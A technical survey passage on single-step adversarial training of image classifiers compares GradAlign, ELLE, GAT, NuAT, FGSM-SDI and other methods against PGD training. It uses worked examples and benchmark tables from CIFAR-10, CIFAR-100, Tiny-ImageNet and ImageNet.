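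Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed GradAlign after studying the four-filter network described earlier. Each filter computes weighted sums over 3-by-3 patches of the image. Under FGSM training at 10/255, the network's robustness collapsed around the sixth epoch, when one filter turned into an edge detector. That filter and its outgoing weights then grew much larger than the others.

A network with a single filter shows why this defeats the attack. The input gradient is zero at every patch whose ReLU unit is off, meaning that it outputs zero. If the patches don't overlap and the outgoing weights all have the same size, the cosine between the gradients at an image x and a noisy copy x + η is

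$$\cos=\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_x\,n_{x+\eta}}}$$

where n counts the units that are on for x, for x + η, or for both. The edge detector leaves most units off on a clean image, but slight noise switches nearly half of them on. Suppose 2% are on for the clean image and 50% for the noisy one, and half of the original 2% stay on. The cosine is then 0.01/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1, close to the 0.08 measured in the collapsed four-filter network. With an ordinary filter, the noise changes few units and the cosine stays near 1.

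In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters to blame, so their penalty acts on the gradients directly.

### GradAlign

GradAlign penalises low gradient alignment between the original image and a random point within the budget:

$$R=1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d$$

The penalty does not depend on the gradients' length, so it is zero for a loss that is steep but linear. For the same reason, GradAlign is not a defence by itself. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used it without FGSM examples, robustness hardly improved.

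Lowering the penalty requires calculating how the input gradient changes with the weights, which is a second derivative. Software computes it by double backpropagation, which records the operations of the first backward pass and then differentiates through them. In the units of work used earlier, each of the two gradients takes two units to compute and about four more to differentiate. Training on the attacked image adds three, for a total of 15 units against 5 for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the same threefold slowdown. By this count, GradAlign takes as much computation as PGD training with six steps.

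They compared it with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and five seeds, and tested the models with a 50-step PGD attack from ten starting points.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
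| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, PGD-2 gives slightly more robustness than GradAlign for less than half the computation. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where PGD-2 becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 prevents those failures.

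Preventing a collapse doesn't make one step as good as ten. GradAlign trails PGD-10 by 2.5 points at 8/255 and by 4.4 at 16/255. The gap is larger on SVHN, where GradAlign scored 42.08% at 8/255, PGD-2 47.28% and PGD-10 52.08%. At 12/255, GradAlign scored 24.04%, PGD-2 14.30% and PGD-10 38.32%.

GradAlign also prevented a collapse on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and 32/255. At 32/255, however, the network correctly classified only 23.07% of clean images and 12.93% of attacked ones, compared with 10% for random guessing. Training for up to 200 epochs at 8/255 did not cause a collapse either, although robustness declined slightly, as it does in long PGD training.

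AutoAttack lowered scores at 8/255 by two or three points, to 44.54% for GradAlign and 42.80% for random-start FGSM, so the robustness isn't an artefact of masked gradients.

The penalty's weight, λ, has to grow with the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a λ of 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. At 16/255, any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. Some runs collapsed at smaller values, and accuracy declined slowly at larger ones. They chose the best values on the test sets, so the reported scores are somewhat optimistic.

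GradAlign did not help on ImageNet. Plain FGSM stayed robust at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 without it, and adding the penalty lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.7 points. Random-start FGSM collapsed at 6/255, with 0.1% robust accuracy against 20.6% for plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at the same budget, where plain FGSM collapsed and random-start FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat their ImageNet runs with other seeds, so which method collapses near the point where one-step training fails may be partly chance.

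Andriushchenko and Flammarion also paired FGSM with two older penalties: the squared length of the input gradient, and CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' curvature penalty, which squares the difference between the gradients at the original image and at the FGSM point. Both of these penalties and GradAlign prevented a collapse at 8/255, with scores between 46.69% and 47.58%. At 16/255, the gradient-length penalty averaged only 13.64%, with large differences between runs, and CURE reached 25.38%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's better result to the fact that it does not depend on gradient length. Training can reduce the other two penalties by shrinking the gradients without making the loss more linear.

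### ELLE: comparing three losses

Linearity can also be tested without gradients. If a function is linear, its value at any point on the line between two others is the matching weighted average of their values. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, turned this into a penalty called ELLE:

1. Draw two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget around the image.
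2. Draw a random α between 0 and 1, and set x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the loss at x_c and the weighted average:

$$R=\big(L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\big)^2$$

In the two-pixel example, the gain in loss is δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − cδ₁δ₂. Here c = 0.5, α = 0.5, and the perturbations are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.4, −0.8).

| Point | Perturbation | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
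| xₐ | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.68 |
| x_b | (−0.4, −0.8) | −0.72 |
| x_c | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.19 |

The average of the first two gains is −0.02, so the difference is 0.21 and the penalty is 0.044. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that for smooth functions the difference is approximately

$$-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,(x_a-x_b)^{\top}H\,(x_a-x_b)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a quadratic loss like this one, the formula is exact and also gives 0.21. ELLE therefore measures curvature along a random line. A single draw can miss it completely: if the two points had the same value at either pixel, the penalty here would be zero.

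The example also shows how the penalty's weight affects training. Without a penalty, FGSM training minimises 1.2 − c and so raises c past its best value of 0.2. Averaged over all random draws, the ELLE penalty is about 0.0148c², so training now minimises

$$1.2-c+0.0148\,\lambda c^2$$

which is lowest at c ≈ 34/λ. A λ of about 170 stops c at 0.2. If λ is 28, c reaches 1.2, where FGSM no longer raises the loss and the true maximum is 2.0. If λ is very large, c stays near zero and the worst case is 1.2, only 0.2 above the best possible. A weight that is too small is therefore much more harmful than one that is too large, which is the pattern Andriushchenko and Flammarion found with GradAlign.

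ELLE needs no double backpropagation. It also works directly with loss values, which change smoothly as training shifts the point where a ReLU unit switches on. GradAlign's second derivatives don't capture those shifts, because the input gradient jumps at that point.

The three extra points each take three units of computation, which raises the total from 5 to 14, just under GradAlign's 15. Yet Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 5.06 minutes for FGSM training, 6.29 for ELLE and 15.89 for GradAlign. Their fast graphics card probably had spare capacity with a small network and could process the extra points in parallel. Timings from work described below fit this explanation. On a much wider network, ELLE's adaptive version took 8.49 hours, compared with 3.44 for N-FGSM and 5.02 for random-start FGSM. The extra points also use more memory.

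The adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. Early in FGSM training, the linearity error was about ten times as large as with ELLE, although training had not yet failed. ELLE-A therefore starts with λ = 0 and sets it to its full value whenever the error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. Otherwise, λ decays a little with each batch.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

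| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| FGSM with ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| PGD-10 | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

GradAlign's clean accuracy at 16/255 has a standard deviation of 15 points, so at least one run seems to have gone wrong. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 58.46% clean accuracy and 20.56% under AutoAttack at that budget, which would put GradAlign ahead of ELLE. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say they couldn't find settings that made GradAlign match ELLE-A at large budgets, and that de Jorge and colleagues had similar trouble tuning it.

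In the same experiments at 16/255, N-FGSM scored 20.59% without a penalty, and adding ELLE-A made no difference. The penalty helps where N-FGSM fails. With a wide residual network at 26/255, N-FGSM scored 3.31% alone and 12.22% with ELLE-A.

Long training is another such case. Over 200 epochs, N-FGSM collapsed on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 18/255 and above, and on SVHN at 8/255 and above. ELLE didn't collapse at any budget tested. But at 8/255, the wide network was less robust with ELLE than with N-FGSM (39.41% against 41.86% under PGD-20). On ImageNet at 2/255, training with ELLE-A also produced a slightly less robust model than plain FGSM, which didn't collapse.

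*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises a related quantity, the error of the linear approximation to the loss, and also scales the attack step. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports, from experiments with a simple network, that high local linearity may be enough to prevent a collapse but isn't necessary. This is consistent with FGSM using only the signs of the gradient.

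### GAT and NuAT: tying outputs together

GAT (guided adversarial training, 2020) and NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training, 2021), both by Sriramanan and colleagues, penalise changes in the network's output f. They train on the clean loss and add a term that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close. GAT uses the squared distance:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

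FGSM-PGI's extra term has the same form but compares the start and end of the attack step. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' summary of GAT and NuAT, δ is random noise instead of an attack.

NuAT compares whole batches. It puts the output changes in a matrix D, with one row per image and one column per class, and penalises the nuclear norm of D, which is the sum of its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns at right angles to each other, in each of which all the rows point along one line. The singular values are the sizes of these patterns. The following matrices each describe two images and two classes:

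$$D_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad D_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The total squared distance is 2 for both. In D₁, both outputs change in the same direction, so there is a single pattern of size √2 and the nuclear norm is about 1.41. In D₂, they change in different directions, so there are two patterns of size 1 and the norm is 2. NuAT therefore penalises scattered changes more than shared ones. It also pushes small changes towards zero as strongly as large ones, whereas the push from a squared distance weakens as the change shrinks.

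Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the GAT and NuAT penalties both favour an output that is constant around each image, which is a special case of linearity. These two methods therefore penalise the slope itself, which GradAlign does not do.

Each update trains on both the clean and the attacked image, which takes 8 units, compared with 5 for FGSM. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.96% for GAT, 47.70% for NuAT and 48.33% for PGD-10 training. Ten-step TRADES, whose loss has a similar structure, reached 50.16%. Under a 50-step PGD attack, GAT scored higher than PGD-10 training (53.30% against 51.82%), so testing with PGD alone would have given the wrong ranking. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 18.79%, compared with 22.87% for GAT and 24.22% for PGD-10 training.

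GAT can still collapse. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, its accuracy was 78.52% on clean images but only 0.54% under AutoAttack. The two-pixel example with c = 1.2 suggests why. The loss at the FGSM point is the same as on the original image, so a penalty on the difference between the two would correct little, even though the loss is 2.0 higher at another corner. Adding ELLE-A, which also samples other points within the budget, raised GAT's robust accuracy to 13.83%, but the results varied considerably between runs.

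### Examples that the attack makes easier

An attack should raise the loss. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) call an example abnormal if the loss falls:

$$L(x+\eta+\alpha s)<L(x+\eta)$$

where η is the random start, s the sign of the gradient there and α the step size. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, restates the work and describes a vicious circle. Training on abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more abnormal examples. The thesis tracks them during random-start training on a budget of 16/255, where robustness collapsed in the ninth epoch, and ties their appearance closely to the start of the collapse.

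The remedy, called AAER, is a penalty that suppresses abnormal examples. It depends on how many there are in a batch and how much the attack changes the network's confidence and outputs on them. Single-step training already computes both losses used to define an abnormal example, so counting them takes almost no extra computation. Lin reports that suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse.

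The definition is strict, however. If the loss is quadratic along the attack direction, it ends below its starting value only when the step is more than twice the best length. In the two-pixel example, this happens only when c exceeds 1.2, but FGSM already misses the true maximum once c exceeds 0.2. A batch without abnormal examples can therefore still contain many poor ones. Images differ in curvature, though, so some may become abnormal well before the average image does.

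A possible reason for such examples is label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues found. LIET, which Pan and colleagues presented in 2025, targets it by trying to remove the label information during training.

### A quadratic upper bound on the adversarial loss

You and Lee replace the loss on the attacked image with an upper bound on it. They derive the bound by treating the loss as a function of the network's class scores, because it has a simple shape in those terms. Below, z denotes the scores on the clean image, Δ the change that the attack causes in them, p the predicted probabilities on the clean image, and y the correct label as a vector with a single 1.

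1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is p − y.
2. By Taylor's theorem, the attacked loss is exactly L(z) + Δ·(p − y) + ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H holds the second derivatives at some point between the clean and attacked scores.
3. With q for the probabilities at that point, H has qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) on its diagonal and −qᵢqⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), which is at most ½.
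4. No eigenvalue of a matrix is larger than its largest row sum of this kind, so ΔᵀHΔ is at most ½‖Δ‖².

This gives the bound:

$$L(z+\Delta)\;\le\;L(z)+\Delta\cdot(p-y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

The changed loss is the sum of the clean loss, a term for score changes that raise the loss, and GAT's squared distance with a fixed weight of ¼. For example, if a two-class network gives the scores (2, 0) to a clean image of the first class, the clean loss is 0.127.

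| Attacked scores | Actual loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 0.018 | 0.389 |
| (3, 1) | 0.127 | 0.627 |
| (1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.865 |
| (0, 2) | 2.127 | 2.604 |
| (−1, 3) | 4.018 | 5.342 |

In the first row, the attack has made the image easier, which would count as progress in ordinary adversarial training. The bound is higher than the clean loss, so training on it discourages a change of this size even when the change helps. Less usefully, raising both scores equally, as in the second row, adds 0.5 to the bound without affecting the prediction. In the remaining rows, the bound becomes looser as the attack has more effect.

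The guarantee covers only the perturbation that the attack finds. If FGSM misses the worst corner, the bound at the FGSM point can be far below the loss at that corner, so a low bound does not prove robustness.

The extra work is the same as for GAT, because each update also needs the scores and weight derivatives for the clean image. You and Lee added the bound to several methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and testing the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

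| Method | Clean, usual loss | Robust, usual loss | Clean, with bound | Robust, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32% | 43.34% | 71.13% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 80.76% | 47.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 79.75% | 47.33% |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 82.14% | 43.52% | 77.60% | 45.51% |
| FGSM-MEP | 81.48% | 48.41% | 80.45% | 48.35% |
| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 48.33% | 80.24% | 49.91% |

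N-FGSM, GradAlign and ELLE-A gain 1.6 to 2.0 points. PGD-10 training gains almost as much, so the bound barely narrows the gap between one step and ten. You and Lee say that every method except random-start FGSM became more robust, but FGSM-MEP improved only under PGD, not AutoAttack. To recover clean accuracy, they also tried shifting gradually from the bound to the ordinary loss during training. This hardly changed clean accuracy for N-FGSM, but for ELLE-A it recovered 3.4 of the 4.5 points lost, without reducing robustness.

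You and Lee think the bound hurts random-start FGSM because it smooths the loss around poor perturbations. A collapse would also explain the result. The clean accuracy of 71% is typical of an early checkpoint, and Wong and colleagues got almost the same figure when they stopped plain FGSM training just before it collapsed. If that happened here, the bound didn't prevent the collapse and may have made it happen sooner.

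The bound loosens as the budget grows and, as expected, the benefit shrinks. For PGD-10 training, the gain under AutoAttack fell from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255. You and Lee report a similar decline for N-FGSM, but those figures are doubtful. Without the bound, they report 34.97% accuracy for N-FGSM under AutoAttack at 16/255, ten points more than for PGD-10 training, whereas de Jorge and colleagues measured 19.00% for N-FGSM.

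## How close cheap training comes to multi-step training

Comparing fast methods across papers can be misleading, as N-FGSM's two very different scores at 16/255 suggest. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to compare them under the same conditions. They reimplemented 19 fast methods and PGD training in one codebase, and trained every model for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and without extra data. They ran each method with three random seeds. Pan, who later compared a new method with these results, gives the perturbation budget as 8/255.

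### Results under one protocol

The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack and training time in seconds for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. The last row is Pan's own method, which adds the penalties of GAT and NuAT to single-step training and resets the weights to their average after a collapse.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
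|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| PGD without it | 44.33% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 | 26.20% | 18.74% | 10,000 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
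| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 | 21.76% | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | about 3,800 | 27.15% | 20.47% | – |

On CIFAR-10, LIET comes within half a point of PGD with weight averaging in 37% of the time. The gap is probably not due to chance, because both methods had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds, which gives the difference between their averages a standard error of 0.12. On CIFAR-100, LIET trails by 0.26 points. On Tiny-ImageNet it leads by 0.11, which is too little to tell the two apart.

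N-FGSM is the simplest method that works on all three datasets. It is 1.0 to 2.7 points less robust than PGD with averaging and takes less than 30% as long. FGSM-RS-CS, a random-start variant designed to make training converge more smoothly, was slightly faster than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points more robust. The ordinary random start is much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points on CIFAR-10.

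Pan and Yao say that the methods' rankings stay broadly the same across datasets, but NuAT is a large exception. It is the most robust of their fast methods on CIFAR-10, yet on the other two datasets it does worse than plain FGSM, which scored 16.62% and 14.87%. You and Lee also found NuAT weak on CIFAR-100. The fast methods also aren't faster than PGD on every dataset. GradAlign took longer on Tiny-ImageNet and was less robust. FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB of graphics memory there, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET.

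Pan's method has the strongest evidence of matching multi-step training. It equals PGD on CIFAR-10, where it takes a little over half the training time, and beats it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. The weight reset never triggered on the two harder datasets, so the lead there comes from the loss terms and their tuning. The method scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet when it used the nuclear-norm weight that worked on CIFAR-10.

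The 0.25-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret because of the tuning. Pan lists AutoAttack scores on that dataset for more than a dozen configurations of the method, but only one of PGD. A nearby setting averaged 26.10%, 0.8 points below PGD. If the test scores guided the choice of settings, selection alone could account for the lead.

### Which PGD result is the baseline

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 15 of their 19 fast methods score higher than PGD training does without weight averaging, but none scores higher than PGD training does with it.

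The second comparison appears to be the fair one. The paper says that every method used weight averaging, but it lists PGD both with and without it. The memory figures suggest that the fast methods kept an averaged copy of the weights and the weaker PGD run did not. On CIFAR-10, PGD without averaging used 1.30 GB, while PGD with averaging, plain FGSM, random-start FGSM and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD without averaging used 4.47 GB and the other four used 4.56 GB. Checking the training code would settle whether the fast methods used averaging.

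Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that weight averaging can significantly raise robust accuracy when combined with data augmentation. In the benchmark, averaging added 6.2 points to PGD training's score on CIFAR-10, far more than the difference between most of the leading fast methods.

The unaveraged PGD score is also low compared with other groups' results. Teymourian and colleagues, You and Lee, and *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) report scores between 46.46% and 48.68% for PGD-10 training with the same network type, dataset and budget. A fast method with a score of 48% would be above the lowest of these three baselines but below the other two.

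Changing an ordinary training setting can make a difference this large. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a slightly different weight decay, the setting that pulls weights towards zero, can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%, and that such an effect can outweigh the improvement claimed for a new method.

A high rank on a public leaderboard is little evidence of whether one attack step would have worked as well as ten. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack but lets entrants choose their own architecture and training data. Pan and Yao point out that its leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images.

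### What PGD tests and checkpoint selection hide

LIET beats PGD training if the test attack is PGD. These are the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results under a 50-step PGD attack and AutoAttack.

| Training | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.53 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.30 |
| FGSM-PGI | 55.82% | 49.89% | 5.93 |
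| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 |

LIET is 1.8 points more accurate than PGD training under PGD-50 but 0.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100. SSAT, which tests several points along the attack step, looks only slightly weaker than N-FGSM until it is evaluated with AutoAttack, which lowers SSAT's accuracy by 13 points.

The benchmark's way of choosing checkpoints can also make a method look more stable than it is. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Plain FGSM's score was low but consistent, at 37.28% with a standard deviation of 0.30, even though the raw weights collapsed with every seed when Pan repeated this training. The reported score doesn't reflect the collapse because it comes from averaged weights, which stayed robust for longer than the raw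 weights, and from the best checkpoint of each run.

The benchmark's published training curves contain 11 such collapses on CIFAR-10. Nineteen fast methods with three seeds each make 57 runs, so if the curves cover them all, about one run in five collapsed. Pan counts a collapse only when PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stays below 10% for three more epochs, which excludes slower failures.

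Selection can also pick a network that has already collapsed. ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27. If two of its three runs were about equally good, both scored about 47% and the third about 3%. The same calculation for the other tests gives the third run about 88% clean accuracy, 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50. A selection rule based on PGD-10 would be unlikely to reject it.

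An unstable method can also be missing from a table. For example, Pan and Yao's Tiny-ImageNet results don't include AAER, the penalty on examples that the attack makes easier. Pan later reports 8.74% for it, with a standard deviation of 11.65.

Pan suggests another check on a model's robustness. Healthy networks largely agree on which images are hard to defend. On 500 validation images, the average rank correlation for surviving AutoAttack was 0.82 across 16 healthy networks, compared with 0.39 for a collapsed network. Much of the agreement reflects how hard the images are in general, since the correlation is already 0.79 for difficulty without an attack. An unusual ranking of the images by difficulty is still a good reason to test a model further.

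Pan is the first author of the benchmark and also of LIET and FGSM-UAP. LIET and three versions of FGSM-UAP take four of the top six places among the fast methods on CIFAR-10. The results may still be right, since FGSM-PGI, from another group, is only 0.1 points behind LIET, and You and Lee found similar gaps to PGD for NuAT (0.6 points) and N-FGSM (3.2). But researchers know best how to get good results from their own methods, so LIET's narrow lead over FGSM-PGI needs an independent test.

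### What the same training time buys

A fast method that matches PGD-10 in a third of the time may not be the best use of that time, because PGD with fewer steps or fewer epochs could run just as quickly. The FastAT Benchmark includes neither option. The benchmark's times for plain FGSM and PGD suggest that LIET takes about as long as PGD-2 would, and Pan's method about as long as PGD with three or four steps. PGD with two to four steps and weight averaging is therefore the most important missing baseline.

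Jia and colleagues made this kind of comparison for FGSM-SDI, a method that learns where to start the attack. It computes the signs of the input gradient on the clean image. A small three-layer generator network takes the image and these signs and produces a starting perturbation within the budget. An ordinary FGSM step from that point gives the training example. Every 20 updates, the generator also trains to make the attack stronger.

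The method computes two input gradients per update, the same number as PGD-2. The following results are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging, going by the paper's description. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

| Training | Epochs | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 30 | 15 | 83.75% | 42.92% |
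| FGSM-SDI | 30 | 23 | 82.08% | 46.21% |
| PGD-10 | 30 | 71 | 80.12% | 46.83% |
| PGD-2 | 110 | 77 | 86.28% | 44.47% |
| FGSM-SDI | 110 | 83 | 84.86% | 48.50% |
| PGD-4 | 110 | 119 | 86.15% | 45.11% |
| PGD-10 | 110 | 265 | 82.32% | 48.68% |

With about 80 minutes of training, FGSM-SDI was 4.0 points more robust than PGD-2 and 1.7 points more robust than a short PGD-10 run. It nearly matched the long PGD-10 run in less than a third of the time. For PGD, reducing epochs worked better than reducing steps. PGD-10 for 30 epochs was more robust than PGD-4 for 110 epochs and took 48 minutes less, though its clean accuracy was six points lower.

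The PGD-2 and PGD-4 baselines are probably weaker than they could be. Their steps add up to exactly the perturbation budget, so an attack that first moves a pixel the wrong way has too little movement left to reverse it. Longer steps would take no extra computation, but Jia and colleagues didn't test them.

Step length can't be the whole explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 networks trailed PGD-10 by only 1.6 points under PGD-50, while the gap is 5.6 points for Jia and colleagues, who took their PGD-2 step length from that earlier work. Since the same attack did much better in another training setup, FGSM-SDI's advantage may also depend on the setup.

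The generator needs both the image and the gradient as input. With only the gradient signs, the network scored 44.26%, practically the same as with PGD-2. Training collapsed when the generator received only the image, and the final network had no robustness. The learned start therefore adds some benefit beyond that of the second gradient, at least in this setup.

FGSM-SDI also came close to PGD-10 in the other experiments. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, FGSM-SDI scored 51.17% in 533 minutes, while PGD-10 scored 51.67% in 1,914 minutes. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 25.23% and 25.48%. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-SDI scored 17.00% to PGD-10's 16.00% and took 31% of the time, although both lost about three points by the last checkpoint.

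### ImageNet, larger budgets and transformers

Single-step training comes close to multi-step training on full-size images when the perturbation budget is small. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with each method and tested it with PGD-50.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 48.67% | 32.66% | 0.00% | 44.5 |
| FGSM-SDI | 49.35% | 36.63% | 21.61% | 66.8 |
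| Free, four replays | 48.28% | 33.08% | 12.92% | 127.7 |
| PGD | 47.98% | 35.41% | 21.17% | 211.2 |

At 2/255, even random-start training matches PGD training in about a fifth of the time, so there is little reason to use more steps. At 4/255 it falls 2.8 points behind, and at 8/255 it collapses. FGSM-SDI beats PGD training at all three budgets, but only under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-100, it led PGD-10 training by 1.7 points under a PGD-50 attack but trailed slightly under AutoAttack. A 1.2-point lead on ImageNet could also disappear under AutoAttack.

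The benchmark also tests only one perturbation budget, 8/255, and the gap between single-step and multi-step training usually grows at larger ones. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 94% of PGD-10's robust accuracy at 8/255 and 86% at 16/255. On SVHN, the share fell from 97% at 4/255 to 69% at 12/255. Matching multi-step training at one budget is therefore poor evidence that a single-step method will match it at twice that budget, even if the method doesn't collapse.

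Most of these results are for convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, may be easier to train with a single step. Teymourian and colleagues found them less prone to collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST. The researchers lacked the compute to test ImageNet, where transformers are more common. A lower risk of collapse doesn't mean one step gives as much robustness as ten.

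### Limits on other norms

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Its robustness collapsed when they limited the perturbation to the usual 8/255 per pixel, but training stayed stable when they instead limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 32/255.

The two limits differ in size as well as shape. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 14 times the Euclidean limit of 0.125. Smaller perturbations also make collapse less likely under the usual per-value limit, so this experiment doesn't show that the Euclidean norm itself is safer.

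Mehouachi and Jabari then tried norms between these two. The ℓp norm adds up the absolute changes raised to the power p and takes the p-th root. It gives the Euclidean length at p = 2 and approaches the largest single change as p grows. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation of size ε changes pixel i by

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

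where g is the input gradient. At p = 2 this is a step along the gradient, and at very large p it becomes FGSM. In between, weak pixels move less than strong ones.

The table shows the formula's results for the two-pixel example, with a gradient of (1, 0.2), a budget of 1 and the original curvature of 0.5. The last column gives the perturbation's greatest possible Euclidean length on a CIFAR-10 image at the same ε, as a share of an FGSM perturbation's length.

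| p | Perturbation | Gain in loss | Greatest length on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.92 | 2% |
| 4 | (0.97, 0.57) | 0.81 | 13% |
| 32 | (0.99, 0.94) | 0.71 | 78% |
| FGSM | (1, 1) | 0.70 | 100% |

Lowering p protects the weak pixel from a move in the wrong direction, but it also makes the whole attack much smaller in an image with thousands of values. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, low values of p prevented collapse but gave less robustness to the usual attacks. Values of 32 and above gave more robustness at first, but only delayed the collapse.

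Their method therefore adjusts p during training. It measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels, using

$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

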